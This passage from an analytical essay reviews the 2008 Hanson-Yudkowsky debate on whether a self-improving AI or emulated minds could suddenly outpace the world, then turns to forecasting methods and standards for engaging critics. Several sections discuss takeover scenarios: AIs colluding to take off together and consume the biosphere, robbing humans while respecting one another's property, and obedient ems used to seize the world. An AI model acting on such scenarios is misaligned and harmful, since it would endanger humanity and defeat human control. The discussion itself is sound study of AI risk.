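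Yudkowsky answered with an imaginary dialogue, "Surprised by Brains", set just before the rise of humans. A skeptic who has only seen natural selection argues that because chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with humans, they will be 95% as good at trading ideas. His opponent replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could offer in return would justify. Hanson accepted the barrier between species but asked what would stop future innovations from spreading as they spread among people now. Yudkowsky thought the obvious answer was that the important improvements would be changes to the design of a mind, and a human cannot install a better cortex. Hanson replied that other AIs, and perhaps ems, might still be able to use those improvements.

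### Minds as sealed boxes

Yudkowsky also objected to the economics. On 24 November he wrote that economists treat productivity improvements as something engineers and scientists produce, without asking how they come up with them. Hanson and a reader pointed him to endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics that tries to explain where innovations come from, and particularly to a 1998 paper by Martin Weitzman on "recombinant growth". Yudkowsky withdrew the remark and went to read up on the subject.

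He gave a better version ten days later. In the models he had read, people make new ideas by combining old ones. A hundred ideas taken three at a time give 161,700 combinations, and a thousand ideas give more than 166 million. Ideas soon outnumber the people available to try them, so progress depends on the supply of people. Yudkowsky pointed out that the models use only this last fact. Any theory with more ideas than people would fit the data equally well, so the fit is no evidence about how minds find ideas or what happens when minds improve.

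On 8 December Yudkowsky made the same complaint about Hanson's picture of the future. He said it contained many little black boxes that resembled humans and cost less, but were not even faster, let alone smarter. The complaint about speed was unfair, since Hanson expected fast ems to develop better chips and better ems. Hanson also expected people to redesign em minds eventually. But he assumed that these redesigns would come gradually, with the easy gains first, and he could not learn from the growth literature whether minds work like that.

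### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

In Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool, tool A helps make a better tool B, B helps with C, and C helps with A. The company plans to spend millions running this loop in private, selling at most a few minor patents, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The potential profit is so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify an investment, but Hanson pointed out that such loops usually stop producing gains quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

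He then said Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1968, six years after Engelbart set out his plan, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had an early start on what Hanson considered the most powerful invention of the century. But its tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

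Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone who does not believe in UberTool should believe in a small team of AIs that improves itself and takes over the world.

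Besides arguing that Engelbart's loop was weak, Yudkowsky replied that the tools never improved the minds using them. He argued that most invention happens in parts of the brain that people can neither observe nor change, so no mouse or word processor will turn an average user into another Engelbart. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms would be changing the equivalent parts of itself.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about this case than they seemed to. Both thought Engelbart's team depended on the outside world for nearly all its progress. Yudkowsky concluded that a project can pull ahead only if it brings the sources of its progress inside, and he thought an AI could do so. Engelbart's failure is good evidence about teams that cannot bring those sources inside.

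Hanson was skeptical of self-sufficiency in general. On 27 November he reposted parts of a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky", which argues that futurists keep imagining space colonies, factories and AIs that need little from anyone else. He wrote that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but that groups that trade remain far more capable.

The same day, Yudkowsky described how the isolated group might catch up. A molecular factory could make its own parts and solar cells. If emulated researchers then ran on computers made by that factory, the project would also have its own laboratory. When a laboratory today develops a 50% faster chip, the immediate effect is small because somebody still has to build a plant to make it. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the chip would speed up all further research at once. Researchers running at ten thousand times human speed would get almost a year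 of work out of a fifty-minute lead. He admitted that nanotechnology might arrive gradually in many countries, without ever giving anyone a sudden advantage. Hanson added that automated production need not be local, since each group could automate one stage and ship its output to the others.

### What lets a winner pull away

On 16 November Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best firm gets ahead of its competitors in a round of innovation. He had ordinary products in mind, such as lawn mowers and cell phones. The main ones sort into two groups:

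| Widens the winner's lead | Keeps rivals close |
|---|---|
| Competitors start with very unequal resources | Firms need supplies from one another |
| Winning once makes it easier to win again | Information leaks, and rivals copy it |
| The first to arrive can cheaply seize and hold a resource | Competitors share standards and design features |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Quality depends on many small choices |
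| Users prefer whatever others already use | Different products suit different niches |
| Laws stop firms from sharing information | Firms own shares in one another |

After Hanson reworded one sentence, Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and suggested more. He cared most about how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. He thought this speed, together with the advantage that past wins give, explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson did not see why AIs would benefit from past wins more than human teams do.

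This was one of the more productive exchanges in the debate because it gave Hanson and Yudkowsky a common list of factors for comparing AI with other technologies. Neither went on to make that comparison factor by factor. Most of their later argument was about two rows of the table, crucial choices and shared standards.

### Architecture and content

Hanson used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean the many small parts that people can add or replace separately. In "Wrapping Up" he imagined a large community of AI developers who have real customers, follow common architectural standards, and share content. Their AIs improve mostly by acquiring more and better content. He thought that whole sector might grow very quickly, but found it hard to see how one project could get far ahead of the others.

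A local foom therefore needs architecture to be very powerful. Hanson imagined twenty deep insights about architecture, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness, just enough to let the same project find the next one. Together they multiply the system's power by 2^20, or about a million. Hanson thought this was nowhere near enough to overtake the world, so a foom would need many more such insights or much stronger ones.

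The calculation is less damaging than he thought. A factor of a million is six orders of magnitude, which is far short of the twenty or more that Hanson had in mind, but it is the top of Yudkowsky's range for getting from the critical point to nanotechnology.

Hanson's better objection was that nobody had shown that such a dense series of powerful insights existed. In his experience, AI researchers kept rearranging a few old architectural ideas while their systems lacked content. He asked whether natural selection had ever produced such a series, and Yudkowsky pointed to the difference between chimpanzees and humans. After their 2011 debate, Hanson answered that humans had surpassed chimpanzees by accumulating culture, which helps only once there is enough of it, so the difference need not reflect a great advance in brain architecture. He also pointed out that fast chips and editable code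 give no team an advantage over another, since every AI project has them.

His 2010 post about cities gives the intuition behind this. New York's organization makes it enormously valuable, yet nobody has a deep theory of why it works or expects one brilliant theory to produce a city that overwhelms all others. Hanson thought that minds, like cities, work by getting a great many details right.

### Cyc

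Both men used Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, as a real case. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko, an earlier program by Cyc's founder, Lenat, but remarked that Lenat had since been "wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson replied with a post called "I Heart Cyc".

Hanson argued that anyone who thought highly of Eurisko should take seriously what Lenat learned from it, which was that AI researchers overrate architecture and that programs learn slowly because they know so little. Lenat's plan for Cyc was to enter facts by hand until the system knew enough to read, ask questions and learn for itself. Hanson conceded that Cyc still held only a small fraction of common sense and gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI soon. But no other source came near it in size and scope, and he expected serious AI projects to import its contents. If Lenat was right about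 architecture, a foom that depended on it was less plausible.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but its statements about Paris or apples would be meaningless, because only human readers had connected those words with anything. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon.

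Hanson objected that a person whose every word was replaced at random could not hold a conversation either. That is true, but such a person could still cook a meal, recognize a friend and eventually learn the new words. Cyc had no comparable abilities, so Yudkowsky's test exposed a weakness. Hanson ended by saying that nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best ability to start with.

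Cyc was a poor test of what divided Hanson and Yudkowsky. It combined the claim that a mind needs a great deal of content with the claim that people should type that content in, and someone could reject the second claim while keeping the first. Yudkowsky's position required that one system be able to acquire the content by itself, faster than everyone else together, which the failure of hand-coded facts did not show.

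### Could AIs copy from one another?

Yudkowsky argued on 3 December that AIs would have trouble sharing what they knew. Programmers could buy databases of chess games, but they could not buy what someone else's program had learned and plug it into their own. It was usually easier to let a new program learn from the raw examples. Even two copies of the same program might form different internal concepts after looking at the same apple, and would then need a special language to exchange them. The ambitious AI designs he had seen at conferences had so little in common that he could hardly imagine any two directly trading what they had learned.

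Yudkowsky thought improvements to code would stay with the AI that made them, for similar reasons. An AI can change its own code far more easily than it can adapt the change for a differently built AI and sell it. A general algorithm might be worth selling, but a buyer able to understand and install it would already be capable of AI research. He expected the takeoff to begin before many such buyers existed.

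He also did not believe in an economy of narrow AIs, each excellent at one job. A human ability such as doing biology research draws on many mental processes at once. He compared an AI that could replace a biologist but learn no other job to an economy that could make toasters and nothing else.

Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that Yudkowsky was describing the early stage of a technology. New technologies start out in many forms, he argued, and some early cars ran on steam. Then people learn what works, most users adopt a few standards, and those who hold out become marginal. He said academic researchers neglect compatibility because they are rewarded for papers, while commercial software developers work hard at it. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture.

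Yudkowsky was right about AI as it stood in 2008, and Hanson had the better account of how industries usually develop. The open question was whether standards would form before an AI could take off. Hanson's argument also depended on fast copying. In "Stuck In Throat" he wrote that the main difficulties came from a takeoff much shorter than the lead one team has over another. If an AI took off in only a week and its nearest rival was three months behind, common standards would not help the rival.

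### Shulman's route from ems to a takeoff

Hanson worked out his own scenario in most detail for ems. He expected that nobody would pay a trillion dollars for a 1% chance of making one, but that dozens of groups would try once the price fell below a billion. Most would fail within a decade. The first project to succeed would have an em that cost more to run than a human worker earned, and the project would then work on many small savings. Hanson doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead, because he could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain. Once ems became cheaper than human workers, some project would start selling them despite the risk of leaks, because the revenue would be irresistible.

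Shulman replied the same day that the leader had something better to do with cheap ems, which was to put them to work on improving ems. Let *s* be the total research done so far, *h* the project's stock of hardware and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s),

and *e* rises as research accumulates. Suppose the project's few thousand human engineers would need ten years to double its efficiency. A thousand times as many ems could do the same work in under four days, if it divided perfectly among them, and the next round would begin with twice as many workers. A national government could supply the hardware by handing over its server farms.

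Shulman wrote that a tenfold increase in hardware could set off an immediate explosion, but his equation does not quite show that. In the equation, ten times the hardware makes growth follow the same curve ten times as fast, but it cannot make growth explosive if it would otherwise die out. The extra speed may still be enough to win a race.

Hanson called the argument a basic economic confusion, because a firm that uses its own ems for research gives up the rent it could charge for them, which makes them less cheap than they seem. Miller added that a promising rival could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman answered that the leader's advantage was sole knowledge of the design. Rivals with plenty of money still could not rent a cheap em from a project that refused to sell, and selling would risk revealing the design. He also doubted that a US or Chinese president who understood the stakes would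 leave such a firm in private hands.

Shulman had the stronger argument here, because he needed none of the assumptions that Hanson found hard to accept in Yudkowsky's case. Ems can speed up research without any deep insight into intelligence. Hanson's own forecast also makes a lead more valuable, since an economy that doubles every month grows by a factor of about four thousand in a year. Hanson could reply that such growth would begin only after ems were cheap and on sale to everyone, but that assumes the leader would choose to sell them.

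Hanson's remaining defense was that ems would be hard to organize, because copies of one person would soon quarrel and split into factions, as twins and movements do. Shulman thought a project could regularly restore ems from saved copies and test them for loyalty. The next day he argued that obedience posed a dilemma for Hanson. In Hanson's future, millions of ems earn barely enough to rent their hardware, and owners evict them when better-trained ems come along. If ems are obedient enough to accept that, a government could also use such ems to seize the world. If they are not, they will probably take the owners' property.

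Hanson rejected both halves. He noted that many poor societies have accepted early death and great inequality without becoming totalitarian. He added that owners could stagger the evictions, track and disable the hardware, or promise retired ems a cheap, slow existence in virtual reality. But any method that lets landlords control ems could also let a government control them, and Hanson said only that he saw no obvious path from one to the other.

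### Whether AIs would respect property

Yudkowsky argued that even if Hanson was right that no AI would outrun the rest, the AIs together could still outrun humanity. People could not install the improvements that AIs traded with one another, and even ems would struggle, since nobody designed the brain for upgrades. Humans would be like a country that cannot receive investment or adopt new technology. Comparative advantage, the principle that even the less productive party can gain from trade, would not protect humans if dealing with slow, unreliable partners cost the AIs more than the humans' work was worth. The AIs might reach a compromise among themselves, take off together and use up the biosphere.

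Hanson's argument relied on institutions. He wrote in "Wrapping Up" that strangers cooperate on a large scale because fighting destroys what they want and property law enforces deals that benefit both sides. AI developers could insure against the harm their creations might do, as he thought owners of dangerous dogs should, and could hold shares in one another's projects. He thought ems would spare humans mainly because killing them would threaten the institutions that kept peace among the ems.

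Hanson also warned that talk of a winner-take-all race could bring one about. People can see any large new technology as a total war, and a group that believes it is in one will stop trading and sharing. Yudkowsky replied that this depends on the technology. He thought expectations mattered for nanotechnology, where sharing would keep everyone level, but that in AI a single further discovery would give one party the option of taking over, however much everyone had shared before.

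The argument from institutions works only if AIs cannot take human property without making their own less secure. Shulman had already given a reason to doubt this when he noted that most genocides of the past hundred years involved the robbery and murder of an unusually prosperous minority. The killers did not have to give up property law among themselves. Hanson never explained why AIs could not likewise rob humans while respecting one another's property.

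## The dispute over which kinds of reasoning to trust

Hanson and Yudkowsky's arguments about growth, copying and property reflected a deeper disagreement about what counts as a good reason for a forecast. Hanson wanted to predict the effects of AI with concepts that economists had already tested on farms, factories and nations. Yudkowsky expected those concepts to fail once human brains no longer did the inventing, so he reasoned from how he thought a self-improving machine would work.

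Psychologists call a prediction based on similar past cases an outside view, and one based on the details of the present case an inside view. For some everyday tasks, the outside view is much more accurate. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who planned their shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to finish an essay ten days early finished it one day early, as they remembered doing with previous essays.

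To apply this lesson to AI, Hanson (2005) suggested in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* collecting cases in which somebody had predicted an unprecedented event, then counting how often the event happened and how long it took. Yudkowsky, in the same exchange, objected that anyone who invents such a category already has an answer in mind, and said one could as easily count the predictions of people whose names end in N. He thought you could look up a real outside view quickly, with few choices to make. Hanson replied that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

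### Three kinds of problem

By November 2008 Yudkowsky had a more careful position. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, divided problems into three cases:

1. If each part of a system behaves predictably, exact calculation works even for something new. Engineers could plot the path of the first moon rocket before they launched it.
2. If many past cases had the same causes as the new one, and people tend to be too optimistic, the outside view works best. Essays and Christmas shopping belong here.
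3. If something is new and the underlying causes have changed, neither method works. The best available method is then the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes and drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the reasons fall heavily on one side.

Yudkowsky put self-improving AI in the third case. He might be able to predict from his theory that progress should speed up at some point, but not that a doubling time would fall by half. He had never thought of checking his theory against historical growth rates until Hanson suggested it in Oxford.

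Yudkowsky had already argued in a June dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*, that the outside view has limits. His character Plato reasons that because waking follows sleep, life must follow death. Plato's opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and does not relight. Past cases cannot settle which comparison to use, and the two would do better to discuss what happens inside a living body. But Yudkowsky also gave Plato the good replies that managers of late software projects always say their project is different, and that two people who agree to discuss inner workings may still agree on something foolish.

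### Moore's Law and its engineers

Yudkowsky concluded from the three cases that one should not project a trend past a change in whatever produces it. He used Moore's Law as his example. In 2008 he did not object to extending the curve to 2015, since the same sort of engineers would still be designing the chips. He did object when the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it beyond the point where a thousand dollars would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. By then much faster and smarter minds could be designing the chips, and the old rate depended partly on how fast human engineers think.

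Moravec's 1988 forecast shows that an accurate projection of hardware can still mislead about AI, because it contains no information about software. He used Moore's Law to estimate the computing power of 2008 and came close. If anything, he guessed too low for the largest machines. He also expected that much power to bring human-level AI by about then, which it did not.

The rule is sensible, but it counts less against Hanson's growth modes than against Kurzweil's curve. Hunting, farming and industry grew for different reasons, so Hanson's series already includes several changes in the causes of growth, and he was projecting what tends to happen at such changes. But he had only three or four examples, and Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect the next change to resemble them.

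The weak inside view has a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky was most confident that technology would advance faster if minds running at a million times human speed did the research, and wrote that he would be "downright indignant" to find otherwise. Few people would disagree, and Hanson also expected fast ems to speed up growth. Whether a single AI would then overtake everyone else depends on how well AIs can copy one another and how hard each improvement is to find, and the arguments on those questions are much less one-sided. Yudkowsky also wondered how the two methods had fared in past cases where they conflicted, but he could not think of one, so he had no record of success to point to.

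### The hammer

Hanson disliked the contrast between "surface" comparisons and "deep" causes. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", on 19 November, he argued that all thinking uses abstractions, which keep some details and ignore the rest, and that an abstraction should be judged by whether it suits its purpose.

Hanson used a hammer to illustrate that whether a feature is deep or superficial depends on what you want to know. To work out how hard a hammer hits, you need its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil. To work out how awkward it is to carry, you need its volume and mass, and to judge it as a wall decoration, you need its texture and color. If a hammer and a mask have similar colors, that helps you judge how they will look together but not how much they weigh. Hanson then claimed that research on innovation and economic growth supplied suitable abstractions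 for machine intelligence, and that by those abstractions the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar to it.

Yudkowsky answered the next day in "Whence Your Abstractions?" that Hanson had left out where the abstractions come from. Volume and mass are not enough to judge how hard a tool is to carry, because a thin pin ten feet long has little volume but is a nuisance to pack. You discover that shape also matters by picturing yourself packing the pin, which means thinking about causes. He added that none of Hanson's examples predicted anything about a hammer by grouping it with other objects. Hanson was making predictions about AI that way, and Yudkowsky thought that using one word, "singularity", for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came close to assuming the conclusion.

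Hanson replied that he based the grouping on Yudkowsky's own scenario, in which a new feedback channel suddenly speeds up growth in a system whose capacity depends mostly on knowledge. Economists had spent decades studying systems like that.

Yudkowsky was right that the choice of group needs a causal argument, and Hanson began to give one in his reply. But Hanson assumed less in his grouping than Yudkowsky said. It includes the rise of humans, in which one species far surpassed all its relatives, so someone could accept the grouping and still think a local takeoff quite possible. Yudkowsky preferred a comparison with the origin of life, where a single replicator gave rise to everything that followed, and that choice favors his conclusion at least as much as Hanson's grouping favors Hanson's.

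### Concepts with a record

Hanson held that people should use concepts that a community of researchers has vetted by testing them against many real cases and against rival concepts. He explained this standard on 3 December in "Test Near, Apply Far". Companies sometimes asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but advised anyone with doubts to test the markets first on topics where many similar forecasts come due soon. Likewise, he argued, an astronomer who invents a new kind of matter to fill the voids in distant space should look for some of it nearby, because new theories are easy to make up and nobody can tell the good ones from the bad in a subject where little is known.

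Yudkowsky asked whether an observer before humans existed could have foreseen what human intelligence would do, using only concepts already tested on a world without it. Hanson answered that such an observer might well have lacked the evidence to do a decent job. This was a large concession, because it meant that relying on tested concepts could fail for the kind of event they were debating. But it gives little support to Yudkowsky's method, because the observer would have had no way to tell the right untested theory from the wrong ones.

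A tested concept can also fit the past in several ways that lead to different forecasts. "Moore's Researchers" rests on two readings of Moore's Law, one measuring progress in calendar time and the other in researchers' time. Yudkowsky pointed out a third that fits the record just as well, in which companies had to increase their spending even faster than chips improved because returns were diminishing. The three readings give different forecasts for a world of very fast researchers.

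### Two untested models

Yudkowsky put the vetting standard to its hardest test when he applied it to Hanson's own work. On 4 December he asked Hanson to suppose that computers had been able to run a human-level researcher at normal speed since 1970. He asked whether chips would have improved at a different rate, and which vetted concepts gave the answer. Hanson pointed to his unpublished 1998 paper, "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", which used one of the simplest standard growth models. He called the paper an "early and crude attempt" at a promising kind of analysis.

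Yudkowsky objected that the paper's machine workers became cheaper but never faster than humans. He asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before it stopped being vetted, and whether Hanson could state the criterion "aloud for all to hear". The next day he published "Moore's Researchers", his own model of researchers who run on the chips they design. On 8 December he asked readers to compare the two models. Both applied mathematics to a situation that nobody had observed, and most economists would probably reject both. He thought "Moore's Researchers" was at least as well supported by experience, because it added fewer new quantities and laws.

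Hanson gave three answers. First, his paper used learning by doing, the standard idea that workers become more productive with practice, to explain Moore's Law instead of taking the law as given. Second, most readers of the blog could not judge which model was better vetted, but the thousands of specialists who had spent decades testing models of growth could. Third, he had already given specific reasons for finding Yudkowsky's model unsatisfactory, such as its treatment of labor.

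These answers do not meet the challenge, since Hanson never stated a criterion. He showed that his paper was made of tested parts, but nobody had tested what happens when computers replace the workers in such a model. "Moore's Researchers" also combines a well-tested part, the exponential curve of Moore's Law, with one untested change. If tested parts are enough, both models pass, and if the whole model must have a track record, neither does. The appeal to specialists is reasonable in general, because people who have watched many growth models fail will know which omissions usually matter. But Yudkowsky had a fair reply, since all their experience concerned economies run by humans. Hanson's specific objections were much stronger than his complaint about vetting and did not depend on it.

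Hanson and Yudkowsky tried to find a referee. Yudkowsky suggested Miller, and Hanson proposed his colleague Garrett Jones, who studied intelligence and growth. Jones had already seen Hanson's paper and liked it. Hanson sent Yudkowsky an earlier email from Jones, and Yudkowsky raised no objection, but the ebook contains no ruling.

Hanson later relaxed the standard. In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), he wrote that a new problem may need some new concepts, but that he objected to people largely ignoring the old ones. He also accepted that the study of AI could change how economists think about growth, once AIs had begun to improve themselves substantially. This position is more reasonable than his 2008 claim that a distant subject was "just the wrong place to try new things".

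### Reference class tennis

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one. In 2010 Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each person answers with a different class. A LessWrong user called taw had classed the intelligence explosion with predictions of a new world, which he said had never come true. Hanson classed it with the beginnings of farming and industry. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the start of design by humans. Whatever happened, someone could say afterward that it had resembled the class he preferred.

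Yudkowsky also accused Hanson of using the outside view to end discussion. In June 2008 Hanson had warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception. Hanson protested in the comments that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually try to stop the conversation. They had a similar disagreement about aliens. Hanson thought the obvious guide to meeting aliens was past meetings between human societies. Yudkowsky asked why the obvious guide wasn't a trend toward more peaceful contact as technology improved, which would predict extremely peaceful aliens.

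In June 2012 Yudkowsky repeated the complaint and accused Hanson of having "one true analogy". Hanson quotes and rejects the charge in *Foom Debate, Again*. He did not think any law required the next transition to look like earlier ones, and he took the past as only a "useful if weak" prior, a starting estimate to be revised by other evidence. He argued that many dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over a few million years, but growth had sped up greatly and lastingly only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more such factor, and most factors do not cause a jump.

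Philosophers have long called this difficulty the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and the frequencies in those classes differ. A man who smokes and runs marathons has one life expectancy as a smoker and another as a runner. With enough data you can look up smokers who run marathons, but for an unprecedented event the narrowest class contains no past cases.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice matters. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened in *s* out of *n* similar cases, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Here, the event is that one lineage or group keeps nearly all the gains from a great transition.

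| Reference class | Times it happened | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Life and human minds | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| Humans, farming and industry | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| Farming and industry | 0 of 2 | 25% |

These figures assume that AI brings a transition of this size, and nobody should take them as serious forecasts. But all of them are well above 1%. Under the same rule, getting an estimate below 1% would require ninety-nine past transitions without an exception.

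In 2013 Hanson argued from how often a new factor causes a jump at all, which gets closer to his low figure. If his "many dozens" of factors were sixty, three jumps would give about 6%, and if 40% of jumps are local, the chance of a local jump is about 2.6%. But this treats an AI's ability to redesign itself as an ordinary factor, and Yudkowsky's whole theory was that it is not. The reference classes therefore cannot settle the matter, and the two men were back to arguing about how self-improvement works.

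Later research on forecasting has not removed the difficulty. In psychologist Philip Tetlock's tournaments in the 2010s, good forecasters often began with a base rate and then adjusted it for the details of the case. Most questions were about events such as elections and conflicts, and had answers within about a year. The results are good evidence for using base rates where many similar cases exist. People now also use the name "outside view" for loose analogies and extended trend lines, which makes these methods seem better supported than they are, because no such test has shown that they work.

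### Who had to prove what

On 18 November Hanson wrote that it was up to Yudkowsky to show why a sudden takeover by one AI was more likely than it might otherwise seem. Yudkowsky came to feel that the burden was unequal. He wrote that he had little left to talk about if Hanson could dismiss every claim about redesigned minds as unvetted.

Yudkowsky called a fast, local takeoff "likely", so he needed good evidence for every step of his argument, including the steps about copying and the difficulty of further improvements. Showing that Hanson's methods might fail was not enough, because their failure would only leave the outcome uncertain. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argues that very high confidence in a fast takeoff was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s because its supporters had not yet dealt with many possible counterarguments.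 By December 2008 Yudkowsky had answered only some of them. Hanson's "less than 1%" was also a confident claim, and it needed more support than a weak prior could give.

The claim that a local takeoff was worth preparing for needs much less support. If there was a 1% chance that it would kill everyone, and a research program could remove a thousandth of that danger, the program would save on average 67,000 of the about 6.7 billion people alive in 2008. At a 10% chance, it would save 670,000. Either figure would justify paying for a few researchers. Hanson agreed that some people should be doing this work, so Yudkowsky had already made his case on that question. Earlier transitions gave local takeoff some precedent, so it had better support than most of the endless other disasters someone could invent and give a 1% chance.

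Preparations that take more effort or carry more risk need a higher probability to justify them. Hanson suggested on 5 December that if all AI projects took the danger seriously, they would isolate their creations, test their values and slow down enough to keep track of progress. Such precautions make sense whether growth is shared among many competitors, as Hanson expected, or local, as Yudkowsky expected. A small team that tries to build the first self-improving AI, to make sure the first one is friendly, depends much more on a local takeoff. If growth would have been shared anyway, the team gains little from being first, and its attempt may help start the race that Hanson feared.

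## What counts as serious engagement with a critic

Readers who share a debater's conclusion tend to think that he handled his critics well. A fair judgment needs a standard that anyone can check against what the debaters wrote. A person engages seriously with a critic if he works out what the objection is and then either answers it or changes his claim. Six tests make this definition easier to apply:

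1. A competent critic is free to object.
2. Each side can restate the other's view in terms the other accepts.
3. Each side answers the other's strongest objection.
4. Each side admits its errors and corrects them.
5. Each side names its cruxes, the points on which its view depends.
6. Each side's later work shows that the criticism had an effect.

Serious engagement requires a competent critic, but a debater deserves little credit for having one. Answering the strongest objection and correcting errors should count most, because a debater can restate the critic's views accurately and name the cruxes without improving a bad argument.

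### A critic who believes the objection

Mill (1859), in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, argued that people must hear an opponent's arguments from those who believe them and will "do their very utmost for them", not only from their own teachers, who present the arguments together with refutations. He also thought that objectors must be able to say when an answer has failed, so a critic who may object once but cannot respond to the reply is not really free to object.

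Mill recommended that people who have no real opponents imagine some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could invent. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, a researcher on dissent explains that this is only second best, because sincere disagreement stimulates other people's thinking and nobody can properly argue with someone who is playing a part.

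Critics also need to know the subject. The philosopher of science Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, gives four conditions for effective criticism in a scientific community: recognized places to criticize, response to the criticism, public standards for judging it, and equality of intellectual authority. Equality means that nobody may win through power or by excluding a relevant point of view, but it does not require everyone's opinion to count the same regardless of training or record.

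Hanson and Yudkowsky shared few standards for judging forecasts. Longino allows people to criticize standards too, as long as they hold other standards or goals fixed. For example, two people who disagree about forecasting methods can still agree to compare how well each method predicted past events.

Even a good critic leaves some assumptions untested. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, points out that assumptions shared by a whole community escape criticism and may even gain strength from having survived so long. She recommends inviting criticism from outside the community. The seven points on Hanson's list of common ground are assumptions of this kind, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had much reason to attack them.

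### Understanding and answering the objection

The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst proposed ten rules for resolving disagreements by reasoning. ICAR's *Rules*, a reference page from a French research laboratory, lists the 2004 version. One rule forbids attacking a view that the other person has not put forward, and the restatement test is a way to check for such attacks.

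Suppose an engineer warns that a footbridge will sway dangerously in strong wind, and its designer replies that it will never collapse. The engineer said nothing about collapse, so the designer has not yet understood the warning. An early misunderstanding is normal, but repeating it after a correction is much worse. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson 2011) counts persistent misrepresentation of opponents as evidence of dishonesty. The restatement test can also go wrong when someone rejects an accurate summary to escape its consequences, so a reader should check whether the correction changes anything important.

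Another of the ten rules requires people to defend the views they put forward when asked. One plain way to break it is to repeat a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation, which Anderson calls dialogic irrationality. In her example, a person who denies evolution says that no fossils show a transition between species. A paleontologist describes a series of fossils running from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier repeats that there are no such fossils. Even someone who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier has not answered the paleontologist.

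Anderson's criterion is easy to satisfy. The denier would have met it by objecting, wrongly, that two of the animals in the series were reptiles. Serious engagement also requires answering the objection that would do the most damage if it were correct. Suppose the footbridge designer replies that the bridge has stood safely for ten years. If no strong wind has blown in that time, she has not answered the engineer, and writing more about the quality of the steel will not help. Critics usually show which objection matters most to them by repeating it or calling it central.

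Anderson applies her criterion only where a dialogue has taken place, so a debater's silence about an objection he never saw does not count against him.

### Changing the claim

Longino calls the response to criticism "uptake", which she explains as "response and change". She thinks a community must tolerate dissenters and also change its beliefs over time because of what they say. But she does not think criticism obliges anyone to give up a view. Someone who learns that an assumption lacks firm support may keep it with less confidence.

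Van Eemeren and Grootendorst are stricter than Longino. By their rules, a person who cannot defend a view conclusively should stop maintaining it, and a critic who has heard a conclusive defense should stop doubting the view. Longino's standard suits AI takeoff better, because hardly any arguments about takeoff are conclusive and her standard leaves room for lowering a probability or narrowing a claim. But her conditions describe whole communities, and readers may learn a great deal from an exchange in which neither debater changes his mind. A judgment about one debater therefore has to rest on what he wrote.

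A correction is worth most when the author carries it through to the conclusions that depended on the error. A bridge designer can easily admit a misprint in a table if none of her conclusions depend on it. But if she admits that she left gusts out of her calculations, she should also recalculate the wind speed at which the bridge has to close.

When someone names a crux, both sides know what evidence to look for. The designer might say that she would close the bridge if a scale model swayed in a wind tunnel at eighty kilometers an hour. Levi Hedge, in an 1838 logic textbook that ICAR quotes, required the parties to a controversy to define the precise point at issue. Someone who names a crux also commits to changing their mind if the evidence appears. A reader can check whether that evidence can be obtained, and whether the person does change their mind when it arrives.

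Some changes in response to criticism take months or years and appear only in later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* contrasts Mill, who thought criticism improves theories, with Karl Popper, who thought its function was to eliminate false ones. A reader can therefore look for a repaired argument or an abandoned one. It is harder to show that the criticism caused the change, unless the author credits the critic or adds exactly what the critic found missing. Later work also has no bearing on what an informed observer should have believed in December 2008.

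### Politeness, length, persuasion and agreement

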